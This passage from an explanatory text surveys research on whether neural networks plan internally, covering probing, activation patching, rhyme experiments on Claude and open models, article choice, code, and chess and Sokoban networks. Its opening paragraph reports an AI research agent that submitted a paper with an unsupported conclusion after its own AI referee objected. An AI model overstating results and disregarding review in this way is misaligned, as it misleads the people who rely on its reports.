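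The sample was only two papers, and they were judged by reviewers who knew that an AI had written them and who had their own preferred approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. A lack of information does not seem to explain these failures. One agent tried six ways of detecting a certain kind of change in data, and when none worked, it concluded that no method of that type would. Its own AI referee objected that six failures could not establish this, but the agent submitted the paper with that conclusion. The human reviewer later made the same objection.

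## Evidence of planning inside neural networks

AI agents often write their plans down, but a neural network could also plan without doing so. Suppose a language model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". It may have represented "accountant" first and picked "an" to suit it, or it may have picked "an" first and then a noun to fit. The text is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to tell which happened.

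*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it. A model that writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But it would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so it meets only the first condition.

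### Reading the activity and changing it

To probe a model, researchers run it on many texts and record the numbers in its layers at a certain token, together with a word the model wrote later in each text. They then train a simple program, called a probe, to predict the word from the numbers. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the numbers contain information about the later word.

If a probe can predict later tokens from a network's activations, this does not show that the network uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, although counting in twos takes no planning.

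Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information represented inside it. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy the numbers it computes at a chosen token from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For example, a model might follow a line ending in "fright" with one ending in "night". If it ends its line with "appear" after researchers copy in numbers from a line ending in "fear", those numbers affect the rhyme. In a related method, called steering, researchers strengthen or weaken part of the model's internal activity instead of replacing it.

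Probing a model's activity and intervening on it can give very different results. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Before a model began writing, a probe could often predict which of four common animals it would choose. The probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama-3 8B, where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activity at the last token of the prompt with activity from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other story's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change. The models may have stored relevant information at other tokens too, but they clearly did not depend much on the information the probe had found.

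### A rhyme represented before the line begins

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to write most of the line before finding a rhyme at the end.

The researchers used a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, each of which tends to be active for one concept. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, because a comparison with "like" leads naturally to a rabbit but not to a habit. Suppressing the feature at other tokens had no effect.

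Anthropic's researchers also inserted features for words that did not belong, such as "green". In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, usually after writing words that made the ending fit. This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

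A model can also produce a couplet of similar quality by improvising. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected its output only just before the last word, and suppressing them did not change the words leading up to it.

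### Looking back at the rhyme or carrying it forward

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat its experiment on Claude because they have no access to the model's internal activity. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 openly available models. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference to the activity at the end of a new line. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present even in models with one billion parameters.

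*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probing with patching in 14 models from three families and reached a more cautious conclusion. The probes could predict the rhyming word from activity at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency. The signal was stronger in larger models. In the Gemma-3 family, the probe did better at the line break than at the next token by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest.

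Ma and Rui got different results from patching, in which they replaced the activity in every layer at one token. The table shows how often the second line then switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The first column is not evidence of planning. Replacing the activity at "fright" with activity from "fear" is much like changing the word itself, so a model that simply looked back at the first line when producing the rhyme would respond the same way. The second column is more informative, because a model that carries the rhyme forward should depend on what it has stored at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. The other models had information about the rhyme there, perhaps only because networks gather information from nearby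 words, but made almost no use of it.

Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information from one token to another. Patching only what these heads copied from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for patching all the activity at the line break in the best single layer. Patching random heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, so these percentages are imprecise. It also measured only how the line ended, so it shows forward planning but not whether the rhyme influenced the words before it.

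The evidence that models choose the earlier words of a line to suit a planned rhyme is mixed. Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the last word, hid the first line, and asked the model to finish the line again. In every model, the new word rhymed with the hidden line more often than chance would predict, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the largest models. But when they removed the last word and had the steered model supply it again, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after those it had written while steered.

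A difference between the tests may explain this. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible and kept steering the model, which may produce the rhyme regardless of the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test could detect a weaker effect. Both results are consistent with the rhyme having a small influence on the middle of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the larger Qwen-3 models usually begin the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second.

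### Choosing a word to suit the next one

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of planning over shorter distances. They gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, like the accountant example, and checked whether each model chose "a" or "an" correctly. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

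In another task, models had to complete text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". They subtracted correctly but did not use the result to choose the verb.

Features for the planned word, such as "accountant", were active before the models wrote "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features, models that had correctly written "an" became less likely to do so. When they made the features five times as strong, models that had failed became much more likely to succeed. Doing the same to random features did not help. The effects occurred almost entirely where the right answer was "an", probably because "a" is far more common and a model can get it right without considering the noun.

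The features for the planned noun, "accountant", seem to act mainly through other features that promote the right article, rather than directly making the token "an" more likely as a word association would. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the "accountant" features while holding the rest of the network's activity fixed, and the effect on "an" was much weaker.

This ability is inconsistent. In a Spanish version, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. The researchers suggest that networks learn to plan separately for each common task, and only after easier ways to improve their predictions run out. Ordinary training may do little to develop planning, because the training text supplies the correct next word even when the model has failed to prepare for it. Reinforcement learning might do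 more, since a model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Plans in computer code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in 60 short programming problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve. They counted the model as planning only if a feature promoted a token that the model would write later. Suppressing that feature also had to change the next token, change something in between, and remove the later token. By this standard, the model planned in 13 problems and improvised in 11. They did not classify the other 36 as either.

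In one problem, the model had to write a Python program that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from 0, so the program refers to the second item as "1". The model wrote the name of the list, a comma, and then an instruction containing the "1". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "1" before the model wrote the comma, it closed the bracket instead, and its program no longer sorted by the second item. The model apparently wrote the comma because it was going to need the "1".

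Plans could also be wrong. In another problem, the correct formula was n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The base model, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, had features for the "2" in this formula but also for a minus sign from an incorrect formula, and it wrote the incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. The base model solved all 11 problems in which the fine-tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which the fine-tuned model had planned.

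Some of these cases may not be planning. Suppressing a feature can make a model write a quite different program, and a token from the original may disappear for that reason alone. The requirement that the feature promote the later token makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Nainani and colleagues found that some features passed both tests even though only one of the ten tokens they promoted most was related to the task.

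### Information that predicts later text by accident

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for plans on the scale of a whole paragraph. In *Parascopes*, they took the activity of Llama-3.2-3B at a paragraph break, inserted it into a copy of the model that had no other text to work from, and let the copy write. The copy's paragraph had an average similarity of 0.43 to the one the original model wrote, compared with 0.20 for a copy that received nothing and 0.82 for the original model writing the paragraph again. A copy that saw the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the activity at the paragraph break was nearly as informative as those tokens.

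The researchers tracked when information about the next paragraph appeared in the larger Gemma-2-9B, using texts that changed topic, such as from blockchain to Mayan architecture. The copy's output had a similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph shortly before the paragraph break, and 0.48 at the break. The model apparently did little to prepare for a paragraph until it was about to begin.

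Such results can also be explained another way. To write the first word of a paragraph about Mayan architecture, a model needs to represent that the paragraph is about Mayan architecture. The same information helps to predict the rest of the paragraph, even if the network has done nothing to prepare for it. In 2024 Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine called this explanation "breadcrumbs" and contrasted it with "pre-caching", in which a network computes something that helps with a later token but not the next one.

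Wu, Morris and Levine tested whether language models compute information specifically for later tokens (pre-caching) or whether the information they compute to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones (breadcrumbs). Training normally adjusts a network's activity at each token to improve its predictions of all later tokens. They trained networks in which this activity was adjusted only to improve the prediction of the next token. If ordinary networks rely on pre-caching, these short-sighted networks should do worse. The short-sighted networks did much worse on an artificial task designed to reward preparation. On ordinary language, the results mostly favoured breadcrumbs, although pre-caching became more important in larger models.

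Anthropic's carrot experiment is hard to explain by breadcrumbs, the idea that what a model computes to predict the next word also happens to help with later words. The next word after the line break was "His", and a model hardly needs to represent a rabbit to write that. In the accountant example, representing the noun does help the model choose the very next word, the article "an". But it helps only because the noun comes after the article, so this still counts as planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

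### Routes the network did not take

An agent that weighs its options has to represent options besides the one it chooses. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by training small networks to find routes. Each network received a list of links between numbered points and had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. In one example, both 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2 were correct.

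The researchers compressed the network's activity into a small set of codes and measured how much these codes revealed about other things, using a quantity called mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If A and B are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so the logarithm and the mutual information are both 0. If each has two equally likely values and they always match, the mutual information is 1 bit, because anyone who knows one value also knows the other.

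How far ahead the networks seemed to prepare depended on the task. Before a network that had learned an artificial grammar started writing, its activity contained only about a fifth as much information about its state ten tokens later as about its state at the start. On the shorter routes, however, the activity contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network may have worked backwards from the goal.

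Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a network wrote one correct route, its earlier activity also contained information about the other. For shorter routes, it contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. For longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45, but it was 1.82 in networks that had learned to predict several tokens at once. These networks also solved more of the longer problems (85% compared with 60%).

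The networks may have held information about both correct routes only because they worked out which points connect to the goal. In that case they would be neither guessing one outcome nor marking several as possible, the two abilities Leahy and Carey distinguish, so the information does not show that the networks treated the second route as an option. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the networks' activity without changing it, so they could not tell whether it affected the answer. A better test would be to suppress the chosen route in a network's activity and see whether the network switched to the other.

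### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Some game-playing networks have learned to look ahead although nobody built a search into them. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search through possible moves that normally accompanies it. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe predicted the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Patching showed that the network used this information, since activity on the squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on its current move.

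In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network that plays the warehouse puzzle Sokoban. The network had learned from rewards alone, without a search procedure or a separate model of the game. Using probes, the researchers could read from its activity where it would later move and push the boxes. When they inserted a different plan into this activity, the network often followed it. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

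These experiments show that a network uses its predictions to choose its actions, which the theorem about world models in capable agents could not establish. They are also closer to the blind corner than the rhyme experiments are. A push in Sokoban changes the warehouse and may make the puzzle unsolvable, and a chess player has to allow for an opponent's reply. When Claude represents "rabbit" at the line break, it only has to write the word later, so the plan doesn't depend on anything outside the model and its failure would affect nobody.

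A language model could plan every rhyme in advance and still be unable to compare speeds for driving around a blind corner, where the outcome depends on whether a child is there. The chess and Sokoban networks do predict the effects of actions, but in games with fixed rules, where only the result of the game is at stake.

Researchers could look for the missing evidence with the same methods. They could give an AI agent a task in which a faster action carries a small risk of injuring somebody, and look for a representation of the injury in its activity before it acts. If the agent normally takes the slower action, they could suppress that representation and see whether it switches to the faster one. They could also check that suppressing random features does not have the same effect. If the agent still took the slower action, its caution might come from a learned rule about such situations,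 as it does in the cached robot. None of these studies of language models included such a test, and most examined fairly small models, partly because outside researchers cannot inspect the activity of the leading commercial ones.
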